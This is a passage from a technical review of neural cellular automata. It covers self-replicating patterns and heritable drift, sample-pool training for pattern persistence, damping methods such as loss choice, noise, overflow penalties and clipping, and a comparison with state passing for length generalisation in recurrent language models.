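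Defenders of the goal theory could still count maintenance as a goal. A rule that has received persistence training would then have a goal that the smiley-face rule lacks, and the two explanations would predict the same behaviour in an NCA. The simpler one has the advantage of specifying the cause, namely which steps the score or training error covered. Pio-Lopez and colleagues propose a useful experiment that would compare systems that evolved only to develop with systems that also learned to regenerate and maintain themselves. A long run without noise would be a further test and would require far fewer resources.

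The paper claims less about biology than its title suggests. Pio-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their cells are highly simplified and that a plausible simulation does not prove that the same mechanism causes ageing in animals. They predict that species that keep growing or regenerating throughout life should age very little, but that would also follow if lifelong growth had kept maintenance under selection. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory has a research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a longevity company.

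### Fish that lay eggs

In the ageing experiments, a single pattern changes as it runs. *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* (Sinapayen, 2023) instead studies patterns that copy themselves and whose copies make further copies. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so any change between generations has to be in the cell states.

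Her simplest model turns one picture of a bacterium into two. When she trained it only on the original picture, it could make the first division but not the next, because the two new bacteria were never perfect copies and the rule had learned to replicate only the exact original. She fixed this by replacing half of each training batch with the model's own previous output. The rule then learned to replicate anything close enough to the original, while the training error still compared the result with the target. Because the bacteria soon crowd a small grid, she moved one of them to an empty grid after each division. By the fifth generation, one bacterium seemed to have two nuclei.

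A second model has a life cycle with two phases. An egg, a small square of black pixels, grows into a yellow fish with three black stripes. The fish then moves left and lays a new egg. Training alternated between the two phases. For 100 generations, Sinapayen moved the first egg of each fish to an empty grid and let it grow, without selecting for any trait. In one lineage, the fish had lost one of its three stripes by generation 98. The stripe returned in generation 99, and a fourth appeared in generation 100.

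The eggs all look like small black squares, but each of their cells contains hidden numbers. Sinapayen treats the full state of an egg as its DNA. To test whether changes are heritable, she calculated how much the eggs differ between generations, and did the same for the adult fish. Larger differences between eggs correlated strongly with larger differences between the fish that grew from them. In another lineage, a stripe developed a fork at around generation 82, and later generations inherited it.

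Another model learned to grow a fish from one egg and a lizard from another. Early in training, some lineages switched back and forth between fish, lizards and hybrids. In one lineage from later in training, the eggs' state changed fairly smoothly over the generations, while the adults switched abruptly from fish to lizard. A system behaves this way when a slowly changing starting point crosses the boundary between two basins of attraction. Many lineages in this model died out because a pattern failed to lay an egg. Sinapayen measured drift in a lineage that survived for 100 generations, so her figures leave out the changes that ended other lineages.

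### Is the drift exponential?

Sinapayen reports that descendants diverge exponentially from their ancestors. For each number of generations $k$, she averaged the squared difference between organisms over all pairs $k$ generations apart. In the lineage with the forked stripe, this average rose faster and faster up to a separation of 82 generations, then stopped rising.

The method can produce such a curve even without an exponential process. In that lineage, the adult fish were all about equally different from the first one until generation 82, when the difference jumped. If this jump were the only change in the lineage, two organisms would differ only if one lived before the jump and the other after it. The share of such pairs rises with the number of generations between the two organisms, as the table shows for 100 organisms numbered from 0 to 99.

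| Generations apart | Pairs | Pairs on either side of the jump | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | 23% |
| 40 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 60 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 80 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 82 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The average difference would rise slowly at first, then steeply, and would level off at exactly 82 generations. This closely matches the reported curve, including the stall. Sinapayen suggests a different cause for the stall, which is that the model can draw only a limited variety of fish. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the jump is in the adults but the curve describes the eggs, although the two are strongly correlated. The lineage also contains smaller changes. Still, the curve alone does not establish exponential drift. Sudden switches, such as the one from fish to lizard, could distort the two-target model's curve in a similar way.

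The evidence for heritable change is that the forked stripe persisted over many generations and that the eggs and adults changed together. This evidence does not depend on the shape of this curve.

### Change under a deterministic rule

Most of these models use a random update mask, which is an obvious source of copying errors. Randazzo and Mordvintsev (2023) attribute the variation in Sinapayen's patterns purely to noise in the cell states during replication. In their own system, *Biomaker CA*, which simulates plant-like organisms that grow and compete for nutrients, most mutations instead change the parameters of the rule. This allows far more variety but carries a greater risk of chaotic drift.

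Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because substantial heritable changes also appeared when Sinapayen trained models in which all cells update at every step. Training failed more often for these deterministic models, but it succeeded for the dividing bacterium. The paper's abstract also claims exponential drift for deterministic automata, but the detailed drift measurements come from the randomly updated models. The evidence from deterministic models shows that inherited changes occur, but not that they grow exponentially.

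Sinapayen considers three explanations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding errors could build up. The graphics processor or some other part of the system could introduce unnoticed randomness. Or the model could be truly deterministic but chaotic, meaning that it amplifies tiny differences until the outcome is unpredictable in practice.

With the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, a single rounding changes a value near 1 by at most about 0.00000006. To reach 0.1 within one life cycle of 96 steps, such an error would have to grow by about 16 per cent per step. Over 100 generations, about 0.15 per cent per step would be enough. Rounding could therefore contribute to differences between distant generations, but it is unlikely to cause visible changes between parent and offspring.

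Sinapayen observed that deterministic runs from the same starting state always seemed to end in similar results, even when these were far from that state. Random variation in the hardware would instead make repeated runs differ. She takes the similarity as support for chaos, but a chaotic system should amplify any small irregularity in the hardware, so that repeated runs end in different places. The runs would be compatible with chaos if they agreed to the last digit, but would count against it if they were merely similar. A direct test would start two lineages from almost identical bacteria and measure whether the difference between them grows.

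Small copying errors could also explain the change, without randomness or chaos. A deterministic rule produces the same output from the same input, but each generation starts from a slightly different input. If $F$ is one full cycle of replication, a lineage is the sequence $x,\ F(x),\ F(F(x))$ and so on. It stays constant only if $F(x)$ equals $x$ exactly, and the trained rule is never that accurate. Each generation can therefore develop slightly differently. If the copying error is consistent, repeated runs would lead to the same distant result, as Sinapayen observed.

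In the basic bacterium experiment, Sinapayen chose at random which of the two offspring to move to the new grid, which introduced chance from outside the automaton. If the upper copy differs systematically from the lower one, different choices would make lineages diverge even under a deterministic rule.

### Why copying accumulates change

After training, nothing checks new eggs against the first egg. Each fish develops from its egg, including any errors in it, and passes on the resulting state. A mistake made in generation 10 therefore becomes part of what generation 11 copies. If every egg were copied directly from the first, each would contain only its own copying error.

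The difference can be calculated for a single number in the egg. Let $d_g$ be its deviation from the first egg after $g$ generations, and let each round of copying add a new random error $e_g$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$d_{g+1} = a\,d_g + e_g$$

The factor $a$ has the same role as in the one-variable example for a single rollout, except that it now describes a whole life cycle. It determines how much of an inherited deviation reaches the next generation. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, the average squared deviation after $k$ generations is

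$$\sigma^2\left(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(k-1)}\right)$$

If $\sigma = 0.01$ and copying passes on deviations unchanged ($a = 1$), the average squared deviation reaches 0.01 after 100 generations, 100 times that of a single copy. With the same $\sigma$, if each life cycle removes a tenth of the inherited deviation, the average levels off at about 0.0005. If each cycle instead enlarges the deviation by 2 per cent, the average grows almost exponentially and reaches about 0.13 after 100 generations. As with short rollouts, training that tests only a few generations can hardly distinguish the three cases.

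A real egg contains many numbers, and $a$ can differ between them. Training pushes the rule to remove visible errors, which may be why the lost stripe returned in generation 99. But the rule can accurately copy deviations in the hidden numbers as long as the fish still looks roughly right. Heritable change is therefore most likely to accumulate in the hidden numbers and to become visible only when it affects how the fish grows.

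This also explains why the changes had limits. Sinapayen found that a model trained to grow a fish turns almost anything into one, including random noise and other pictures. The fish-and-lizard model never produced a flower. Ettore Randazzo, who co-wrote *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, made a similar point in a published review of her paper in May 2023. His work on self-replicating neural networks had shown that they inevitably diverge unless some fixed structure and noisy training create basins of attraction. In Sinapayen's models, the rule is the fixed structure, and reusing earlier outputs in training provides the noise. Randazzo therefore called the variation "bounded" and compared it to his own experiments, in which flowers could take on any number of colours but always remained flowers.

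Sinapayen says that making the mutations non-heritable was trivial, but she does not describe how. In terms of the equation, each life cycle would only need to shrink inherited deviations in the hidden numbers as well as the visible ones. New errors would still occur in every generation, but they would no longer add up.

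## Training on states the rule has produced itself

A pattern lasts only if the rule shrinks deviations from it, and the rule can learn to do this only at steps where training measures an error. Persistence training therefore keeps measuring the error after the pattern is complete.

The most direct method is to run longer rollouts and compare the grid with the target several times along the way. With $K$ comparisons spaced $T$ steps apart, the error is

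$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(x_{kT})$$

where $\ell$ is the mean squared error of the visible channels. Every term after the first penalises a pattern that has left the target since it was finished. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev and colleagues expected this method to turn the target into an attractor, but decided against it because of its cost in time and especially memory.

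Spitznagel and Keuper measured this memory use on a 64 × 64 grid. Training an NCA with 19,376 parameters on batches of 16 rollouts, each 32 steps long, took 2.8 GB, 14 times as much as a conventional image network with 2.8 million parameters. Since memory grows with the number of steps, rollouts of 4,096 steps would need roughly 360 GB. Storing only some of the intermediate states and recomputing the others during the backward pass saves memory but takes longer.

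Very long rollouts also make gradients hard to use. In the one-variable example with a growth factor of 1.02, a small change at the start is about $10^{35}$ times as large after 4,096 steps. With a factor of 0.98, it shrinks to about $10^{-36}$ of its original size. The gradients that reach the early steps from late comparisons would therefore be either extremely large or practically zero.

### The sample pool

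Mordvintsev and colleagues instead split the long run into short rollouts and used a sample pool to carry states from one rollout to a later one. The procedure has six lines, of which the last five repeat throughout training:

1. Fill the pool with 1,024 copies of the seed. Training then begins just as it does without a pool, and older states enter only when the rule has produced them.
2. Draw a batch of 32 states at random. Because the pool is much larger than the batch, a batch can contain seeds, half-grown patterns and old patterns together. If all the states had the same age, the rule could specialise in that age.
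3. Sort the batch by error and replace the worst state with the seed. Otherwise the pool would soon contain only grown patterns, and the rule could lose its ability to grow one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Replacing the worst state also removes failed patterns. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that this made early training more stable than replacing a random one.
4. Run the rule from every state in the batch, for 64 to 96 steps as before. Keeping the rollouts short keeps the memory cost at the level of ordinary training.
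5. Compare the results with the finished picture and update the weights. The target is the same however old the starting state is, so a rule that completes the picture and then lets it decay has a high error.
6. Put the results back in the pool in place of the states drawn. This allows patterns to grow older than a single rollout. It also replaces states from earlier versions of the rule, so that training doesn't keep correcting mistakes the rule no longer makes.

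*A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata* (2025) applies the method to robots that each act as one cell. The aim is a configuration that stays stable for a long time. Returning each batch to the pool lengthens the episodes as training continues.

With a pool, a short rollout can start from a state that earlier rollouts produced, so a small deviation can keep growing from one rollout to the next. A growth factor of 1.02 multiplies a deviation by about 4.9 over 80 steps. A deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.0049 after one rollout, 0.024 after two, 0.12 after three and 0.56 after four. The error is then large enough for the gradient from that single rollout to push the growth factor down.

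Training from the seed alone also gives no gradient for the hidden number that rises by 0.005 per step, because that number affects the colour only after step 200. With a pool, some rollouts start at around step 160 and end at around step 240, by which time the colour has fallen by about 0.4. The gradient then links this fall to the rise in the hidden number.

Training treats each stored state as a fixed input, so gradients never cross from one rollout into the one before. If a mistake in a hidden channel at step 50 has no visible effect until step 300, in a later rollout, training can't trace the effect back to the mistake and can only change how the rule responds to the faulty state later on.

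### How old the stored states become

If each batch contains 8 states and the program resets one of them at random, a state has a 7 in 8 chance of surviving each draw and goes through 8 rollouts on average. With an average of 80 steps per rollout, it lasts about 640 steps, although the gradient covers only the latest 64 to 96. A batch of 32 with one reset raises the average to 2,560 steps.

In the one-variable example, this lowers the largest growth factor that can pass. The limit is about 1.053 at step 96, about 1.008 at step 640 and about 1.002 at step 2,560.

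The ages of starting states vary widely around these averages. With a batch of 8, about a third of rollouts start from a state that has already gone through at least 8 rollouts, but only about 1 in 900 start from one that has gone through at least 51, or nearly 4,100 steps. The length of training also limits how old states can get. Zuo and colleagues used batches of 8, a pool of 1,024 and 8,000 training iterations, so each place in the pool was sampled about 62 times. Even a state that was never reset would typically reach only about 5,000 steps.

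An old state is also the product of many successive versions of the rule. With these settings, about 128 iterations pass between two draws of the same state, so the weights change roughly 900 times between its first rollout and its eighth. Aging 640 steps in the pool is therefore not equivalent to a 640-step rollout of the final rule.

Resetting the worst state instead of a random one changes which states survive but not their average lifetime, since there is still one reset for every 8 rollouts. A pattern whose error stays low may remain until the end of training, while a badly deformed one is usually reset the next time it is sampled.

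This is especially useful for dead grids, which can't recover and contribute no gradient. Under random resets, a dead grid would take up a place in the batch 8 times on average. However, the rule gets little practice repairing severe deformations, because most leave the pool before another rollout can start from them. The rollout that caused the deformation still counts towards the error once. The ranking also ignores the hidden channels, so it doesn't help remove states whose hidden values have drifted while the picture stayed intact.

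Spitznagel and Keuper's software uses a simpler pool. Each rollout starts from a stored state with a fixed probability and from a fresh one otherwise. When the pool is full, the software removes the oldest entries, whether or not their patterns have failed.

### Erasing parts of the pattern

Late in training, most states in the pool are close to the target, so the rule is mainly trained to correct small deviations. Whether it can repair large ones depends partly on chance. Mordvintsev and colleagues let three models with the same training settings grow for 100 steps, then removed half of each pattern or cut a square from its centre. The lizard regrew well, but responses varied widely between the models. Nothing in the training prevents a model from growing uncontrollably, failing to respond or collapsing completely after severe damage.

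They therefore added damage to the training procedure. From a batch of 8, the program replaces the worst state with the seed and sets a randomly placed circle to zero in each of the three best. Choosing the best states ensures that the damaged patterns were nearly complete. The rule then has the usual 64 to 96 steps to restore the picture, and the results return to the pool. Models trained in this way also repaired rectangular cuts, which were not part of the training.

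The purpose is to enlarge the basin of attraction so that more distant states lead back to the target. A larger basin might also make undisturbed patterns last longer, because a deviation would have to grow further before the pattern left the basin.

### Thirty models compared

Zuo and colleagues tested this by training 30 models with the same architecture, optimiser and amount of training but different starting states. Ten models always started from the seed, ten used a pool, and ten used a pool with circular damage to half of each batch. In each group, five models grew a flower and five grew a heart. All 30 had an error below 0.02 at step 96, but their later behaviour differed greatly.

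| Training | Target | Median error at step 96 | Median error at step 4,096 | Retained at step 4,096 | Mean recovery from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Flower | 0.000066 | 0.26 | 1 of 5 | −46% |
| Seed only | Heart | 0.000019 | 0.34 | 1 of 5 | −46% |
| Pool | Flower | 0.00011 | 0.00065 | 5 of 5 | −7% |
| Pool | Heart | 0.000061 | 0.000085 | 5 of 5 | +4% |
| Pool and damage | Flower | 0.00043 | 0.00070 | 5 of 5 | +85% |
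| Pool and damage | Heart | 0.00057 | 0.0013 | 5 of 5 | +99% |

Eight of the ten seed-trained models were off-target at step 4,096, while all 20 pool-trained models retained the pattern. If the type of training made no difference, the chance of all eight failures falling among the seed-trained models would be about 1 in 130,000. Four of the ten models trained with a pool but no damage were more accurate at step 4,096 than at step 96.

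The patterns lasted to step 4,096, which is more than six times the average lifetime of a state in this pool and well beyond the ages common in training. This is what one would expect if the pool had produced a rule that shrinks deviations in every rollout, because such a rule has no built-in time limit. Consistent with this, small disturbances shrank on average in all ten models that used the pool alone.

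Training patterns to persist made them less accurate. The median error for the heart at step 96 was three times as high with a pool as without one, and 30 times as high with a pool and damage, though both errors were still far below the limit of 0.02. This may be partly because the same small network had to learn more tasks in the same number of iterations.

The recovery scores come from a separate test. At step 96, Zuo and colleagues erased a circle from the pattern and let the rule run for another 80 steps. The score is

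$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{E_{\text{damaged}} - E_{\text{final}}}{E_{\text{damaged}} - E_{\text{before}}}$$

A full repair scores 100 per cent, no change scores 0, and a pattern that gets worse scores below 0. The models trained with a pool alone kept their patterns for thousands of steps but barely repaired the damage on average. Keeping a pattern and repairing one are therefore separate abilities, at least for wounds of this size. The scores of the seed-trained models are harder to interpret because their patterns tend to drift after step 96 even without damage, which also lowers the scores.

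Damage training greatly improves repair, but in this experiment a pool alone was enough to make undisturbed patterns persist, and may have worked slightly better. A pattern counts as "retained" if its error is at most 0.15. Under the stricter limit of 0.02, all ten models trained with a pool alone would still pass at step 4,096, but two of the ten with damage training would fail. Those two, a flower and a heart, had errors of 0.04 and 0.10, both much higher than at step 96. When Zuo and colleagues switched off the living mask at step 96, two of the five hearts with damage training went off-target, while every model trained with a pool alone kept its pattern.

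The study covers only two pictures, one architecture and one main learning rate, with five models for each combination of picture and training method. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. A pattern that is retained at step 4,096 may also be lost by step 40,000. One flower trained with a pool alone had an error of 0.00011 at step 96 and 0.0098 at step 4,096, about 90 times as much.

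### Removing the pool

Spitznagel and Keuper trained an NCA to grow any of five emoji, depending on a label that every cell receives. They trained one version with a pool and one without. In each test they let the pattern grow for 149 steps, then either erased part of it or changed the label to a different emoji, and scored the result at step 449. Their score has the same form as Zuo and colleagues' but uses a trained image network to measure how different two pictures look.

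| Training | Recovery after damage | Recovery after a change of label |
|---|---|---|
| With pool | 59% | 96% |
| Without pool | −196% | −125% |

A score of −196 per cent means that, after the damage, the pattern deteriorated further by almost twice the amount of the original damage. Spitznagel and Keuper report that models without a pool drift or collapse instead of recovering.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pool on persistence, however. Their training procedure applies damage and label changes only to states from the pool, so a model trained without the pool gets no practice in recovering from either. The score compares the pattern with its condition 300 steps earlier, so it reflects both failure to repair the damage and any drift that would have happened anyway. Zuo and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it includes models trained with a pool but no damage.

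Design choices other than the pool also affect recovery. With the same pool, a version whose cells could sense a wider neighbourhood recovered 98 per cent of the damage, compared with 59 per cent for the version in the table.

### Other tasks with the same problem

Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues at Google (2020) found that NCAs that analyse photographs can also become tied to the number of training steps. In *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata*, they trained a rule to divide photographs of cats and dogs into animal, outline and background, aiming for a correct result at step 40. The ordinary method, with full rollouts from a fresh start, gave slightly higher accuracy at that step, but its results were worse at earlier and later steps and broke down after several hundred. This happened even though the training error included every step after the first third of the rollout.

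Their remedy resembled a sample pool. They trained on rollouts of only 10 steps and often kept the cell states, the photograph or both for the next rollout. The decline became much slower but did not stop. One likely reason is that training rarely included old states. The program reset half of the states before step 40, and at that rate only about one in a thousand would reach step 400.

The results became stable for hundreds of steps only when Sandler and colleagues also gave each cell a reset gate:

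$$s_{\text{new}} = r\,z + (1-r)\,\bigl(s + U(s)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the cell's state, $U(s)$ the network's increment, $z$ random noise and $r$ a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the state. When $r$ is above zero, the gate shrinks the old state, so past errors fade. Without the gate, the state values kept growing, in some models exponentially. Both versions reused states at the same rate, so the gate must have limited the growth in a way that reuse alone did not.

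More recent NCAs that solve puzzles also rely on a pool. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a rule with about 10,000 parameters to find paths through mazes. It solved all the test mazes on a 201 × 201 grid in runs of 13,000 steps. They found that success on larger grids and longer rollouts depended on training with stored states and random disturbances. In their view, training with stored states simulates a long rollout without having to backpropagate through all of it.

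A pool can stabilise only the properties that the error measures. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper tried to train an NCA to solve Sudoku puzzles directly as pictures of handwritten digits. The NCA either drew clear digits that broke the rules of Sudoku or followed those rules while the shapes of the digits drifted. They solved the problem by having a separate network with fixed weights draw the digits.

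### Recurrent language models

A recurrent language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and summarises what it has read in a state of fixed size. In many current models, the update has the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ represents the token, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ determine how much the model keeps and adds. Such a model can in principle read texts of any length, but its predictions often deteriorate when a text is longer than those in training.

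In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) explain this with the unexplored states hypothesis. Training normally starts from a state of zeros and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the model encounters only a subset of the states that a long text can produce. With enough training, it overfits to this subset and fails on the others. In one series, a model with 85 million parameters began to fail on longer texts only after its training data exceeded 7.5 times the amount that a common guideline recommends for its size.

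To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained three finished versions of the language model Mamba-2 for another 100 steps each, with different starting states. The original training had used texts of 2,048 tokens, and the extra steps added about 0.02 per cent to it.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Still fails | Still fails |
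| Noise with the mean and spread of the model's own final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Still fails |
| Final state from a different text (state passing) | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens |

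The results suggest that the starting states have to resemble states the model actually produces, and that variety alone is not enough. Whether a state comes from the same text makes little difference, so the model doesn't need to train on long texts. With 500 additional training steps, state passing extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

State passing is close to a sample pool. The program starts from zeros, the equivalent of the seed, 10 per cent of the time so that the model can still begin a new text. By the same calculation as for the pool, a state passes through 10 texts on average, or about 20,000 tokens, and the models again worked far beyond that length. Unlike an NCA, which has to keep returning to one picture, a language model must keep changing its state with the text.

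The language models also needed very little extra training. Zuo and colleagues trained each NCA from scratch, so they did not test whether a short period of pool training could stabilise a finished seed-trained model.

A state can be unfamiliar to a model without being unusually large. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192. After training with state passing, the spread stayed nearly constant over the length of a text but was higher than before at almost every position, and the model still worked. *PAR* (2026) nevertheless controls size directly in language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. After each pass, it rescales every token's state to its size after the first pass, and training also sets targets for intermediate steps. In experiments that removed one of these components at a time, the models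 needed both to handle longer tasks.

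## Limits on the cell state: bounded values, added noise and an identity channel

Damping is any method that stops state values or updates from growing. Keeping the state at a fixed size, as *PAR* does in language models, is one example. NCA researchers use several damping methods, often together, and have mostly not tested them separately. The clearest measurements come from cells that classify handwritten digits.

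### Cross-entropy and squared error

In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, Ettore Randazzo and colleagues placed cells in the shape of a digit and trained them to identify the digit they form. Each cell receives the brightness of its own pixel, which stays fixed, and has 19 channels that it can change. Nine are for communication and ten stand for the labels 0 to 9. The cell's answer is the label with the highest value. During training, the team used a sample pool and 20-step rollouts, and sometimes swapped the digit for another, so the cells had to be able to change their answer.

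The first version used cross-entropy, the usual training error for classification. It was accurate on average, but a few cells in many digits kept switching between labels. Randazzo and colleagues therefore also counted the digits in which every cell gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. They then trained two more versions with squared error, one with random noise added to its updates.

| Training error | Correct cells at step 200 | Full agreement at its peak | Full agreement at step 200 |
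|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.3% | 77.9% (step 80) | 66.2% |
| Squared error | 94.7% | 85.5% (step 175) | 85.2% |
| Squared error with noise | 95.3% | 88.2% (step 190) | 88.1% |

The first and last versions had the same share of correct cells at step 200, but their agreement differed by 22 percentage points. With cross-entropy, the state values grew throughout the run, while the updates stayed roughly the same size. With squared error, the updates quickly shrank as the cells approached agreement, and the state values levelled off.

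The two errors differ in what they demand of a cell that already has the right answer. If $c_k$ is the value of label channel $k$, $y$ is the correct label, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, the errors for one cell are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln\frac{e^{c_y}}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{c_k}}, \qquad L_{\text{SE}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}(c_k - t_k)^2$$

Suppose the correct channel has the value $z$ and the other nine are 0. The cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + 9e^{-z})$, which is 1.46 at $z = 1$, 0.059 at $z = 5$ and 0.0004 at $z = 10$. It never reaches zero, so raising $z$ always lowers the error a little more. The squared error is $(z-1)^2/10$, which is zero at $z = 1$ and rises to 1.6 at $z = 5$, so training pushes values above 1 back down.

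Cross-entropy also sets no common scale for the cells' values. Adding 100 to all ten channels leaves it unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between channels. Two neighbouring cells can therefore predict the same class with very different values, which makes it harder for one shared rule to decode a neighbour's state.

A sample pool does not solve this problem, because cross-entropy gives a smaller error to an old state in which the correct label has a larger lead. Training on such states can reward the rule for increasing that lead further.

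Randazzo and colleagues suggest that this growth keeps the cells signalling. As long as the label channels keep rising, the updates can't approach zero. Each cell's neighbours receive changing inputs and change their own states in response, even after all the cells agree on a label. The hidden channels used for these signals may grow as well. The measured updates fit this account, but comparing the three versions does not isolate the cause. A model trained with cross-entropy and a separate limit on its values would show whether growth itself causes the disagreement.

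### A replication that measured accuracy

Spitznagel and Keuper repeated the comparison with their own software. They replaced the digit at step 150 to test whether the cells could adapt, and measured the share of correct cells.

| Training error | Steps 20 to 30 | Step 149 | Step 449, after the change of digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 94.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 95.3% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

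Cross-entropy was slightly more accurate before the change and equally accurate 300 steps later. Accuracy hardly differed in the original experiment either. Spitznagel and Keuper did not report agreement, so their results are not evidence against the difference in agreement. If every digit had 100 cells, an accuracy of 98 per cent could mean that every digit has two wrong cells and none reaches full agreement, or that 2 per cent of digits are entirely wrong and all digits reach full agreement.

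The replication shows that a classifier trained with cross-entropy can remain usable for a few hundred steps. If an application averages the answers of all cells, a few that disagree may barely change the result. Growth in state values matters more when every cell has to be right or the rule has to run much longer.

### Noise added to updates

The noise in the digit experiment had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and was added to every update before the update mask. It is meant to make the rule more stable by giving training information that a rollout without noise lacks.

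Suppose a random number $e$ with variance $\sigma^2$ enters a channel during a rollout, and the rule multiplies it by $A$ before the final step. On average, it adds $A^2\sigma^2$ to the squared error. Training can lower this term only by making $A$ smaller, which means learning to shrink deviations. Without noise, a rollout that matches the target exactly has no error, even if the rule would strongly amplify a deviation.

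The effect is large in the one-variable example. With noise of 0.02 at each of 96 steps, the average squared error at the end is about 0.43 for a rule that multiplies deviations by 1.02, and about 0.01 for one that multiplies them by 0.98. Without noise, and with a starting deviation of 0.001, both errors are below 0.00005. Noise can thus expose a slow instability within the normal training horizon, without using more memory.

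In the digit experiment, however, adding noise made less difference than switching the training loss from cross-entropy to squared error. The switch raised full agreement at step 200 by 19 points, and noise added another 2.9. Randazzo and colleagues did not test noise with cross-entropy. The noisy runs also covered only 200 steps, so they do not show whether agreement would last for thousands.

Noise does not guarantee that a pattern will persist, either. The smiley face evolved under noise more than six times as strong and still lost its eyes. Noise during training helps expose deviations that grow within a rollout, but not failures too rare to occur in most rollouts.

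### Penalties on large values

Squared error gives the label channels a definite range, but the communication channels still have no targets. In the stabilised digit model, most state values were below 1, but a few were still much larger. An overflow loss covers these channels too, penalising any value outside a chosen range.

Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021), in *Towards self-organized control*, used one to train an NCA that balances a pole on a moving cart. For an $N \times N$ grid with six channels per cell, their penalty is

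$$L_{\text{overflow}} = \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\bigl(\operatorname{clip}(s_{ijc},-5,5)-s_{ijc}\bigr)^2$$

The clip function returns the nearest number between −5 and 5, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A value of 4 adds nothing to the sum, 5.1 adds 0.01, and 7 adds 4. The penalty therefore pulls values back towards the range more strongly the further they are outside it.

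For an NCA that produces textures, Spitznagel and Keuper use absolute differences instead. The penalty is $\max(c-1,0)+\max(-c,0)$ for a colour value $c$ and $\max(|h|-1,0)$ for a hidden value $h$. This keeps colours between 0 and 1 and hidden values between −1 and 1. The penalty's gradient has the same size however far a value is outside its range, so it corrects small excesses more strongly than the squared penalty does.

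In 100 test runs of one model, the pole-balancing NCA kept the pole up for an average of 13,273 time steps, with a standard deviation of 11,905. The grid updates 50 to 60 times per time step, so an average run contained about 730,000 updates. Variengien and colleagues added the penalty specifically for long-term stability, but they also used a sample pool, damage and noisy updates. They did not train a version without the penalty, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown.

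Their tests also show that the model was still sensitive to noise after training with noisy updates. Its average fell from 13,273 time steps to 1,296 when the updates were noisy during the test as well.

A penalty can also lose its effect after the training horizon. Zuo and colleagues used the same overflow penalty for all 30 models in their comparison of training methods. At step 4,096, the largest absolute value ranged from 0.99 to 1.09 in the ten models trained with a pool alone, and from 1.02 to 8.55 in the ten seed-trained models. A penalty is only a term in the training error, so it is never applied to seed-trained rules after step 96.

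### Clipping, smaller updates and decay

Clipping builds the limit into the rule itself:

$$x_{t+1} = \min\bigl(\max(x_t + f(x_t),\,-l),\,l\bigr)$$

No value can then exceed $l$, at any step and in any state. However, *NFPO* (2026), a paper on training control systems for robots, points out that a hard clip has a gradient of zero outside its range, so the optimiser can't move a value back once it has crossed the limit. In an NCA, the zero gradient would interrupt the backward pass through a channel at every step where that channel hits the limit, so the channel could stay there while training received no signal through it.

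*NFPO* recommends the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches its limits smoothly. A version suited to a cell state is $x_{t+1} = l\tanh\bigl((x_t + f(x_t))/l\bigr)$. With $l = 3$, this function turns 1 into 0.96, so the network has to add about 0.04 at every step to hold a colour at 1. The function itself also shrinks small deviations around that colour by about 11 per cent per step, whereas a hard clip leaves values within the range unchanged. But far outside the range, the gradient of the smooth version also becomes very small. *NFPO* analyses a different kind of model, so its results do not measure how well either method works in an NCA.

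Another option is to multiply every update by a factor $\epsilon$ below 1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon f(x_t)$$

When the update $f$ is scaled by $\epsilon$, a small deviation from the target $p$ changes by a factor of $1 + \epsilon f'(p)$ per step. Reducing $\epsilon$ corrects overshooting. If $f'(p) = -2.5$, a full update multiplies deviations by −1.5, so they change sign and grow. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor is −0.25 and they quickly disappear. But smaller updates only delay slow growth. If $f'(p) = 0.02$, halving the updates lowers the factor from 1.02 to 1.01, and a deviation of 0.001 still reaches 1, in about 695 steps instead of 349.

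Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest in *Self-Organising Textures* (2021) that three features of the design keep the changes from one step to the next small: random skipping of updates, purely local communication and quantisation (storing numbers at low precision). Training with a pool prevents their textures from decaying, but the textures still move continually, so small updates evidently do not guarantee a state at rest.

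Updates could also shrink on a schedule, with $\epsilon$ falling towards zero as the rollout gets longer. That would eventually freeze any picture, right or wrong, and the cells could no longer repair damage. They would also need a shared clock, which the 2020 model was designed to work without. In the digit model with squared error, the updates shrank without a schedule, because the trained rule produced smaller changes as the cells neared agreement. Those cells could still respond when the digit changed.

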